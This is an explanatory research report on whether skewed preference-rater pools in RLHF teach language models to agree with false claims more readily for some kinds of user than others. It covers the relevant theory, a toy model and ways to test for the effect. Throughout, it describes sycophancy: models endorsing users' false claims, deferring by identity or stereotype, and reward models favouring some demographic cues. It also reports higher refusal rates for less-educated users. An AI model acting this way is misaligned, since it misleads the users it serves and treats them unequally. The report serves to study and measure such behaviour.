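# Whether preference raters teach language models to agree with some users more than others

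## How preference ratings train a model, and what unequal agreement means

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In part of this training, people or other AI systems read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

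Models trained on preference ratings often agree with their users too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Researchers have paid less attention to whether models do this equally with all users. A model might correct a false claim from one kind of user but go along with the same claim from another. One possible cause is who gave the ratings and how the developer combined their votes.

### From a choice to a trained model

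The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. Next they collect comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. In this last step, the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and training shifts the odds of one answer against another. The people whose choices are used in training make up the rater pool. Some are paid annotators, and some are ordinary users whose votes or clicks a company has kept.

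A comparison consists of a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a note of which one won. To turn many such notes into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. If 73 raters in 100 prefer y₁, the fitted lead is about one point. The other 27 may have been careless, or they may have been a different sort of person with a consistent view of their own. The formula treats both cases alike because it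 has only one scale of quality for each prompt.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its result. This matters when someone compares scores across two prompts.

The last step rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from its starting point. Without the charge, training would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The ideal solution has a simple form:

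π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Training starts from a policy π₀ and multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. With β = 1, a one-point lead over a rival answer multiplies the odds against that rival by 2.7; with β = 3, by about 20. β therefore measures optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. In Lambert's textbook, β scales the penalty instead, so a larger β means less pressure, and anyone comparing settings across papers has to check which convention applies. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, draw N answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score, in which case pressure rises with N.

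Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Inverting the formula for the ideal policy gives the score that would have produced the change from the policy before training, π₀, to the policy after training, π. That score is (1/β) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the raters' choices in one step. An auditor has no reward model to examine, but can still compute the implied score from the two policies.

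Developers also use language models as AI judges to compare or grade answers, either in place of human raters or alongside them, largely because they cost much less. In Constitutional AI, an early example from Anthropic, the judge works from a written list of principles; other systems give it a rubric of grading criteria. An AI judge has leanings like any other rater and is part of the rater pool. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when it was trained against rubrics that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the effect is possible but is little evidence of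 how common it is.

### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user where the facts or sound judgment call for correction or qualification. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define it formally by scoring whether an answer endorses the position that the user's message conveys, true or false, and then averaging that score over prompts whose position is false. Agreeing with a user who correctly says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach therefore doesn't count as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build their whole evaluation on the need to label each claim's validity before calling agreement with it a failure.

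Many claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so it helps to have a rule about how an answer agrees. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions for sycophancy. The user must express a belief, preference or assumption; the answer must shift towards it; and the shift must weaken factual grounding, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth and politeness alone do not meet the second condition. A model can express sympathy for a user who has been ill all week and then explain that antibiotics will not help.

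A model can also be right to change its answer, as when the user supplies a fact it lacked. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. They gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim that a certain answer was right, and varied who made the claim. Models followed false claims from other sources as well as from the user, and did so more often when the source looked credible. When the test included questions where the suggestion was correct, Claude Opus 5 appeared much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, taking up the user's answer 21% of the time against 78%. But Opus 5 also took up a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, so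 a low sycophancy score may partly reflect a general resistance to suggestions.

### The accommodation gap

A user cue is anything in the prompt, the stored profile or the memory of past conversations that signals who the user is. It may be an outright statement ("I'm a retired farmer") or something less deliberate, such as a dialect. Take a fixed set of n false or unsupported claims, and present each one to the model twice, with cue g and with cue h. The accommodation gap is the agreement rate in the first case minus the rate in the second:

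Gap(g, h) = (1/n) Σᵢ [P(agree | claim i, cue g) − P(agree | claim i, cue h)]

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up the flu faster. The claim is false, because influenza is a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. One version of the message comes from a 68-year-old retired farmer and the other from a 30-year-old graphic designer, and the wording is otherwise identical. If the model agreed with the farmer on 36 of 200 such false claims and with the designer on 22, the rates would be 18% and 11%, a gap of seven percentage points. The gap measures only inequality, so it has to be reported with the overall rate. A model that agreed with both users 60% of the time would have no gap but would be far worse.

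The example works only because neither a user's age nor work in graphic design is evidence about antibiotics. If one of the users had been a pharmacist, that would have been weak evidence for the claim. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies cues of this kind, including the statement "I am an expert in this area". A model that gives more weight to such a user may be reasoning sensibly and still endorse a falsehood. When a cue bears on the claim, a gap in agreement reflects deference to both the person and the evidence, so it is weaker evidence of unfairness than the same gap between two laypeople.

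There is some direct evidence that agreement varies with the user. In *Intersectional Sycophancy*, Maltbie and Raval (2026) ran 768 conversations, six per persona, with 128 invented users who differed in race, age, gender and confidence. Sycophancy scores were highest for Hispanic personas. Scores also differed sharply between models, averaging 2.96 for GPT-5-nano and 1.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists an earlier finding of a difference between Arabic and English. These results concern finished models and do not show whether the rater pool or something else caused the differences.

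### What people confuse with the gap

A model can express one group's opinions no matter who is asking. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics and found them poorly aligned with those of several demographic groups. In everyday use, a model trained on such scores would agree more often with the favoured groups because their members more often make claims it already endorses. Its accommodation gap could still be zero, because it could give the same verdict on a claim whichever user made it. This is why the comparison holds the claims fixed across users.

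The separation is less clear when the model infers a user's opinions from a label. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on political questions, giving them a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. The description alone could shift a model's stance, and a model's response to descriptions did not reliably predict its response to opinions. A gap in agreement between users may therefore come from stereotyping or from a general tendency to defer to one kind of user. If it comes from stereotyping, it should be largest on claims that fit the stereotype.

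Legitimate personalisation also makes answers differ between users. A model may write more simply for a child, reply in Spanish to a Spanish speaker, or draw its examples from farming, and none of this counts towards the gap so long as the false claim gets the same correction. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports that personalisation generally made models more validating in tone, but that they challenged users' assumptions more as advisers and gave way more as social companions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. However, they compared a profile with no profile, and an increase that is equal for everyone does not change the gap between users.

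Some users may get worse answers for reasons other than agreement. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and a Claude model of that period on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. All three were less accurate when a short biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker of English. These users had asserted nothing, so the errors were not agreement. The models are old, but the distinction between error and agreement still holds. Asking each question with the same description of the user, but without the user's claim, shows how much of an apparent gap in agreement is ordinary error. Refusals also need a separate count, because a model that declines to answer cannot agree, so frequent refusals could hide a gap. The Claude model refused almost 11% of questions from less educated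 foreign users.

### The links that need separate evidence

Four things must be true for a rater pool to cause an accommodation gap, and each needs its own evidence. No known study traces a difference between raters through all four.

1. **Raters differ by group.** People of different ages, countries, politics or education must choose differently between the same answers, by more than the noise that separates any two individuals.

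2. **The difference concerns agreement with users.** Groups could disagree about length, humour or politics and still be equally hard on flattery. The comparisons that count are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's claim and the other corrects it.

3. **The reward model ties it to user cues.** Reward models do react to who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores an identical answer higher when the prompt describes a white or male person. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), most of the reward models gave different scores to matched text in standard American English and African American English, though the favoured dialect changed with the task. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares three reward models on identical answers and finds large effects of the user description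 in opposite directions. Yet a bonus that goes to every answer under one cue cancels out in training, because only differences within a prompt matter. What has to change with the cue is the reward tilt: the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers to the same prompt.

4. **Training carries it into behaviour.** Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove conditions under which training against a tilted reward increases sycophancy, but they do not compare kinds of user. A gap might also exist before any rater has voted, since the text from which a model first learns has its own habits of deference. The quantity to explain is therefore the change in the gap between the starting policy and the trained one, and to attribute that change to the raters someone has to vary the raters and hold the rest of the training fixed.

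## How a skewed rater pool could produce unequal agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues give a mathematical theory of how raters' choices can make a model agree more with users in general. They first work out how training on a given reward affects agreement with false claims, then ask which rater choices would produce such a reward. A small extension with two user cues shows what would have to happen for the model to agree with some users more than others.

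### How training turns a tilted reward into more agreement

Recall that ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr). Dividing by a constant Z, the average of exp(βr) over answers from the starting policy, makes the probabilities add up to one again. Let A equal 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 when it corrects the claim. Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the rate of agreement on a prompt:

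change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, here across the starting policy's answers. So agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers. Training can therefore increase agreement even if nobody intended it, as long as agreement tends to accompany whatever is rewarded. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, such as whether an answer contains a refusal.

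Because A takes only two values, the formula simplifies. Write p for the starting rate of agreement, m₁ for the average multiplier among agreeing answers and m₀ for the average among correcting answers:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose agreeing answers all score one point more than correcting ones and β = 1. A policy that starts at 30% agreement ends at 54%, while one that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. A model that nearly always gives the right answer has little agreement for the reward to amplify. Any effect of the raters should therefore be easiest to find on claims where the starting policy sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

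When pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is close to βp(1 − p) times the reward tilt. By Theorem 2, if the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, then agreement rises at every β up to some limit β₀. The theorem does not give a value for β₀, and above it the direction can reverse, so the average tilt is a safe guide only under weak pressure. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of this reversal, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. Correcting answers then average 0.5, so the tilt favours agreement. If agreement starts at 30%, it rises to 31% at β = 0.2 but falls to 7% at β = 1, because most of the probability moves to the few corrections that score 5.

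Choosing the best of N samples works in much the same way, except that the multiplier depends on an answer's rank rather than its score. The multiplier is N × F^(N − 1), where F is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. Agreement rises if agreeing answers are common near the top of the ranking.

### How raters' choices produce the tilt

Only mixed pairs show directly whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are log[share / (1 − share)], where share is the proportion of raters who choose it. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 0.58 at 64% and −0.16 at 46%. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs that the starting policy would produce.

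The reward tilt is positive exactly when B is positive (Theorem 4), provided that the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices, comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can give any score to any answer. The best-fitting reward then reproduces every win rate, so the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds for that pair. Averaging both sides of this equation over mixed pairs gives the tilt on one side and B on the other, so the two are equal, not just the same in sign.

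A simple count of wins can give the wrong direction for the tilt. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers win 60% of their mixed pairs, while the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the time overall, yet B is −0.09 and the tilt favours correction. The rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins because, under the formula, a 1% win rate corresponds to a very large difference in scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the overall win rate is arbitrarily close to 100%.

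Real raters will not fit the formula exactly, and a mixed pool makes a misfit more likely. Even if each of two groups follows the formula, the average of their choices generally does not. Theorem 5 allows for this:

tilt ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average error in the fitted win rates on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted win rates must lie between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose they lie between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by two percentage points on average. The allowance is then 0.22, so a win rate of 56% on every mixed pair would guarantee a tilt towards agreement. With an average error of five points, the win rate would have to be 64%. The allowance matters because in one example with four answers, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction.

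B measures a preference for the user's stance, whatever that stance is. It can be positive for two users who hold opposite views on the same subject, so a politically balanced dataset may still teach a model to agree with everyone. Agreement is unequal only if B differs between kinds of user, so a positive B alone is not evidence of unequal agreement. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, but Shapira and colleagues found that the tilt they measured in real reward models did predict whether stronger selection raised or lowered agreement.

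### Why raters might prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. First, a rater may choose the kinder or more face-saving answer to support the user's feelings, without sharing the user's belief. Second, a rater may prefer the answer that matches their own belief, which is called self-agreement. If the rater has the same misconception as the user, the agreeing answer looks correct to them.

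A rater's wish to support people could apply to every user equally, but a preference for responses that match the rater's own beliefs favors users who share those beliefs, so which users get more agreement depends on who is in the pool.

There is some evidence that support is a motive. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that they felt supported more than that they mistook a false answer for a true one. However, they were judging replies to their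 own messages, so the user and rater were the same person, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide better evidence on whether raters favor answers they agree with, because their raters had not written the prompts. The researchers took 200 questions on 20 contested American issues from Reddit and generated answers with several AI models. They asked 7,434 people for their own positions and for ratings of the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the more liberal side gave answers from its own perspective an average approval of 0.75 and answers from the conservative perspective 0.48. The conservative side gave 0.74 to its own and 0.47 to the other. Answers presenting both sides scored nearly as high as those taking the rater's side, at 0.69 and 0.68. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval fell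 by 26 points when the answer included both views.

These were questions of value, with no misconception to correct, and people rated single answers instead of choosing between two. The results show that raters favour their own side, but they don't show that raters would favour a falsehood. The Reddit questions ranged from strongly for to strongly against, so an analyst could use the same data to test whether raters also reward an answer for matching the questioner's view, after controlling for the raters' own views.

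Older work suggests that raters may also fail to spot the error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, while the other agreed with it persuasively. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Some may have shared the belief and others may have found the false answer convincing, but distinguishing the two would require a record of what each rater believed beforehand.

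### The author-coupling conjecture

If self-agreement is a large part of the problem, it should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers (author-coupled labelling), since that person certainly holds the belief in question. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling.

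Existing comparisons between datasets are only suggestive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points on Community Alignment, a dataset from paid annotators in five countries that contains both kinds of labelling. The conjecture predicts a larger difference on Chatbot Arena, but the datasets also differ in their topics, answers and instructions to raters, and the researchers did not split the results by who had written the prompt.

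Community Alignment would allow that split. Its 3,603 annotators judged answers to the researchers' prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). An analyst could compare B between the two kinds of prompt for the same annotator. A difference might still come from the prompts, because people ask about different things when they choose the topic. A new experiment could address this by giving each annotator's prompts, with the answers, to a second annotator and comparing their choices.

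### A toy model with two kinds of user

The theory so far concerns the average user. This report uses its own toy model, with invented numbers, to illustrate how the rater pool could make agreement unequal across users.

There are two kinds of user, M and N, and every prompt contains a cue that shows which kind is writing. In the training data, M users state false beliefs that only M raters share, and N users state false beliefs that only N raters share. The rater pool is 80% M and 20% N, and the developer assigns prompts to raters at random. Raters pick the agreeing answer in 70% of mixed pairs when they share the user's belief and in 40% when they don't. The starting policy agrees with both kinds of user 30% of the time, and β = 2. For each cue, the reward model gives one score to all agreeing answers and another to all correcting answers.

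On prompts from M users, agreeing answers win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of mixed pairs. On prompts from N users, they win 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into reward tilts of 0.58 and −0.16. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × tilt), which is 3.16 for M and 0.73 for N. Both start at odds of 30 to 70, so agreement rises to 57.5% for M users and falls to 23.7% for N users. The policy began with no accommodation gap and now has one of 34 percentage points.

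The table changes one feature of this arrangement at a time.

| Arrangement | Agreeing answer wins (M, N) | Agreement after training (M, N) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed pool, as above | 64%, 46% | 57.5%, 23.7% | 33.8 points |
| Pool half M and half N | 55%, 55% | 39%, 39% | 0 |
| Cue hidden from the reward model, equal numbers of prompts | 55% for both together | 39%, 39% | 0 |
| No self-agreement: every rater picks agreement 55% of the time | 55%, 55% | 39%, 39% | 0 |
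| Author-coupled labelling | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 0 |

In this model, the gap appears only when there is a skewed pool, self-agreement and a visible cue. Hiding the cue closes the gap whatever the mix of prompts, but the mix still affects the level at which both groups end. If M users wrote 80% of the prompts, that level would be 50%. Hiding a cue from a real reward model would be much harder, since spelling, dialect and the subject of the question can all reveal the user's group.

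The gap between the groups and the average level of sycophancy can also change independently. Switching from the skewed pool to the balanced one raises agreement with N users from 24% to 39% and lowers agreement with M users from 57.5% to 39%. With equal numbers of M and N users, average agreement falls only from 40.6% to 39%, so a developer who tracked only the average would barely notice the change. Author-coupled labelling also closes the gap, but raises agreement to 70% for both groups, the highest rate in the table. This equality depends on the two groups being equally attached to their own beliefs. If M users picked the agreeing answer 80% of the time and N users 60%, author-coupled labelling would give 87% and 49%.

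The size of the gap depends on pressure and the starting policy. The gap is 16 points with β = 1 and 63 points with β = 4. If the starting policy agreed with false claims only 2% of the time, the same ratings from the original skewed pool would produce rates of 6.1% and 1.5%, a gap of under five points. Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair would widen the gap because it discards the minority's votes.

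The accommodation gap in the toy model depends on the assumption of one score per cue. The gap compares two users who make the same claim, but self-agreement depends on whether the rater believes the claim, not on who makes it. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure flu should prefer the agreeing answer whether the user is a farmer or a designer. The toy model has a gap because M users in the training data tended to say things that most raters believed, so the reward model learned to reward agreement with M users in general. A reward model that assessed every claim separately would instead favor agreement with the claims most raters believe, whoever makes them, and there would be no accommodation gap.

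Raters might also be more lenient towards people like themselves, even when the claim is identical. That would create a gap without any shortcut. To detect this leniency, a developer would have to show raters the same claim and the same two answers and change only the description of the user.

### Other explanations for a gap

A finished model could agree with some users more than others for reasons unrelated to who rated its answers, such as stereotypes learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier stages are partly responsible for sycophancy in general, but they did not compare kinds of user. If pretraining stereotypes cause the gap, it should exist before preference training and persist if the raters change.

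Checking whether the gap grew during training is not quite enough to rule this out, because the gap can grow even when raters treat both kinds of user the same way. Suppose the starting policy agrees with M users 30% of the time and with N users 20%, and the reward then favours agreement equally for both, with the tilt of 0.58 from the toy model. Agreement rises to 57.5% and 44.1%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13.4. The difference in log-odds stays the same, because training multiplied both sets of odds by 3.16. Analysts should therefore compare the change in log-odds for each cue. Under ideal training with a single score for each type of answer, that change is β times the tilt, and a difference between cues means that the reward favoured agreement more for some cues than for others.

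Sparse data could also produce a gap. If few prompts come from N users, the reward model may poorly estimate what raters wanted for them. In the toy model, the true win rate for N prompts is 46%. An estimate from only 100 mixed pairs could easily fall between 36% and 56%, which would put trained agreement between 12% and 41%. With 10,000 pairs, trained agreement would fall between 22% and 25%. A gap from this source should change size, and perhaps direction, when the developer draws a fresh sample of comparisons. It should shrink as the developer adds prompts from N users, even if the same raters judge them. In practice, a reward model with little data on N users may instead apply what it learned from M users, which would make the error more consistent across samples.

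Alternatively, raters may reward agreement no matter who is speaking. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers as better in quality, and none of the participant traits examined significantly changed how strong that preference was. This fits a general liking for validation. It is weaker evidence that raters treat users equally, because the experiments tested whether different people like being agreed with, not whether raters are equally willing to see different users agreed with. If this explanation is right, preference training raises the log-odds of agreement by about the same amount for every cue, and changing the make-up of the pool makes little difference.

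| Explanation | Gap before preference training | Effect of balancing the raters | Effect of more prompts from rarer users, same raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed pool with self-agreement | Not needed | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Stereotypes from pretraining | Present | Little change | Little change |
| Sparse data on some users | Not needed | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Raters reward agreement with everyone | Not needed | Little change; average stays high | Little change; average stays high |

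Several of these causes may operate at once. A skewed pool and sparse data are the hardest to separate, because a company that recruits few N raters will often have few N prompts as well, especially if its raters write the prompts. A developer can separate the two by having N raters judge the N users' prompts in place of the original pool, while keeping the prompts, the answers and the number of comparisons fixed. Under the toy model's assumptions, the agreeing answer's win rate on those prompts would rise from 46% to 70%. If sparse data were the only cause, the win rate would stay the same, apart from sampling noise.

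## How to measure whether a model agrees with some users more

Before looking for a cause, a developer needs to know whether the finished model has an accommodation gap and how large it is. The basic test is to give the model the same false claims from different users and count how often it agrees with each user. The hardest part is keeping everything else the same, including the grading.

### Designing the test

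People who know the subject should label each claim's validity before any model answers it, so that a persuasive answer cannot sway their judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. The accommodation gap concerns invalid and unsupported claims, but it helps to include valid ones too. If a model agrees less with designers than with farmers even when both are right, it is generally less likely to agree with designers, and making it stricter with farmers would solve only part of the problem.

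The tester then writes several versions of each message that differ only in the user cue. Two versions should contain the cues being compared, a neutral version should leave out any description of the user, and a placebo version should include irrelevant personal details, such as a recent house move. The neutral version shows whether the model is unusually lenient with one user or unusually strict with the other. The placebo shows how much agreement changes because the message is longer and more personal. The tester should also describe each kind of user in several ways, since a model might react to one odd phrase. Dialect is harder to test, because rewriting a claim in another dialect changes its wording. A speaker of that dialect has to confirm that the meaning and degree of confidence have stayed the same.

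To separate agreement from ordinary error, the tester uses four kinds of prompt: one with neither a user description nor a claim, one with only a description, one with only a claim, and one with both. In the earlier antibiotics example, the model agreed with the farmer on 18% of false claims and with the designer on 11%. Suppose the same two users ask neutral questions on the same subjects, and the model gives the farmer the false answer 8% of the time and the designer 4%. Then four points of the seven-point gap come from ordinary error, and the other three come from a difference in how the model responds to the users' claims.

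A test needs more than one answer to each message, because a model that gives in to the user 20% of the time will usually not do so in its single most likely answer. A test that records only that answer could therefore show no sycophancy. For the audit of a sycophancy benchmark in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers to each question, with some randomness in the wording.

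Graders, whether human or AI, should see the claim, its validity label and the answer, but not the user cue. Suppose a grader who sees the cue catches 90% of real agreement but mistakes 5% of corrections given to designers and 8% of those given to farmers for agreement. If the model agrees with both groups 10% of the time, the measured rates will be 13.5% and 16.2%, a false gap of nearly three points. Errors that are equal for both groups are less harmful because they only shrink a real gap. With the 5% rate for both, a true gap of seven points would appear as six.

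An answer may reveal the cue to the grader, for example by beginning "As a farmer, you'll know...". Fu and colleagues told their models not to mention the user's identity, which helps hide the cue but also changes the behaviour being tested. Alternatively, the tester can remove phrases that reveal the cue before grading, then check whether a second grader can still guess it.

The analysis should compare the two answers to each claim and then average the differences. Suppose the model agreed with both users on 16 of the 200 claims, with only the farmer on 20 and with only the designer on 6. Comparing claim by claim gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points for the gap. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples gives 0 to 14, because the model agrees with some claims more readily than others and this method counts that variation as noise. Even with pairing, 200 claims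 is a small test. If the paired answers differed as often as in this example but the true gap were three points, the tester would need about 1,100 claims for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Political identity and stated opinion

Research on political sycophancy goes back at least to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that some models matched users' views more than 90% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, and later researchers have tried to determine what models were responding to.

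Fu and colleagues tested the effects of a user's identity and opinion separately, using 450 dilemmas about American policy, 90 each on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. One item described a minimum wage that raised low earners' pay by 20% while 12% of small businesses moved operations elsewhere. Thirteen models commented on each item alone, with a description of the user, with a first-person opinion, and with both. The descriptions covered nine groups from the Pew Research Center's typology of the American public. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right, and the researchers measured how far each cue moved the score from that for the news item alone.

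The description moved all 13 models towards the politics of the group, even though the user had stated no opinion. To compare models, the researchers took the difference between a model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. With descriptions alone, this difference was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. With opinions alone, it was 10.3 points for Llama and −5.2 for Kimi, which moved left when the user leaned right and right when the user leaned left. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to descriptions and susceptibility to opinions was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look resistant to its users' politics.

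When given both a description of the user and the user's opinion, models moved by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points expected from adding the two separate effects. The description sometimes outweighed the opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8 points to the right. Shifts caused by a description were also harder to spot. The judges found that 18% of comments on the news item alone treated one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% with a description and 38% with an opinion.

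The descriptions contained much more than labels, though. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" is a paragraph long and lists the group's views on abortion, same-sex marriage, military strength and Donald Trump. The prompt also told the model that it was writing for this user, which encourages some tailoring. The opinions have problems too. One published "right-leaning" opinion, written in the voice of a left-wing user, ends by asking whether paid leave should become a right. A left-leaning reply would agree with the user, but the experiment would count it as identity overriding opinion.

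The judges add further uncertainty. When the prompt contained both cues, the shifts measured by any two judges correlated at between 0.38 and 0.76. On 100 of these answers, the judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. Two of the three judges were also among the models tested. In one published example, the judges gave an average score of +8.5 to a comment that suggested balancing the environment against the local economy. That score is in the band for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first. These problems cast doubt on the size of the shifts and the ranking of models, but they are less likely to explain why all 13 models moved in the expected direction.

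The experiment also measured political stance rather than agreement with false claims, and a shift in stance does not always produce an accommodation gap. Suppose a model agrees with conservatives on 30% of unsupported right-leaning claims and 10% of unsupported left-leaning ones, and with liberals on 10% and 30% respectively. It stereotypes both groups, but over a balanced set of claims it agrees with each 20% of the time, so the gap is zero. A tester who used only right-leaning claims would wrongly conclude that the model favours conservatives in general. The test needs claims from both sides, with results reported for each side and overall.

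Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *AI Pandering*. An AI model played five kinds of American voter, each in three tones of voice, and debated immigration, vaccines and elections with ChatGPT and Grok. Each voter argued for its own positions, so identity, opinion and the strength of the evidence all varied together. The centrist said that vaccines are broadly safe and effective, while the right-wing populist said that drug companies and regulators were financially compromised. A chatbot that agreed more with the centrist might have been following the evidence. The AI voter also decided when the chatbot had come to agree with it, so that measure was not blind to the user's identity. This design can show how much two people's conversations might differ, but it cannot isolate an accommodation gap.

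### What a user profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured unwarranted agreement directly with SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented users. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's work and the nature of AI. They also vary in the user's tactic, such as flattery or hostility, in the stakes, and in how open the user seems to correction.

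An AI grader is told in advance how valid each claim is. It rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any answer that fails to correct a claim that needed correction. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers, and the consensus verdict of five experts on 93% of another 99.

The researchers ran 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile of the user the message was written for raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of a different user, chosen to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, raised it by only 0.35 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both conditions used the same messages, so the models agreed inappropriately about 6.6 points more often when the profile matched the message.

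That difference reflects how well the user fits the claim, so it is weak evidence of which groups get more agreement. It is averaged over hundreds of invented users and could be the same whether or not the models were more lenient with, for example, older people. Some of the extra agreement might be reasonable if the profile made a claim about the user's own life more plausible. To measure an accommodation gap with SycoDrift, an analyst would have to compare groups of users on the same claims, including claims that fit neither group.

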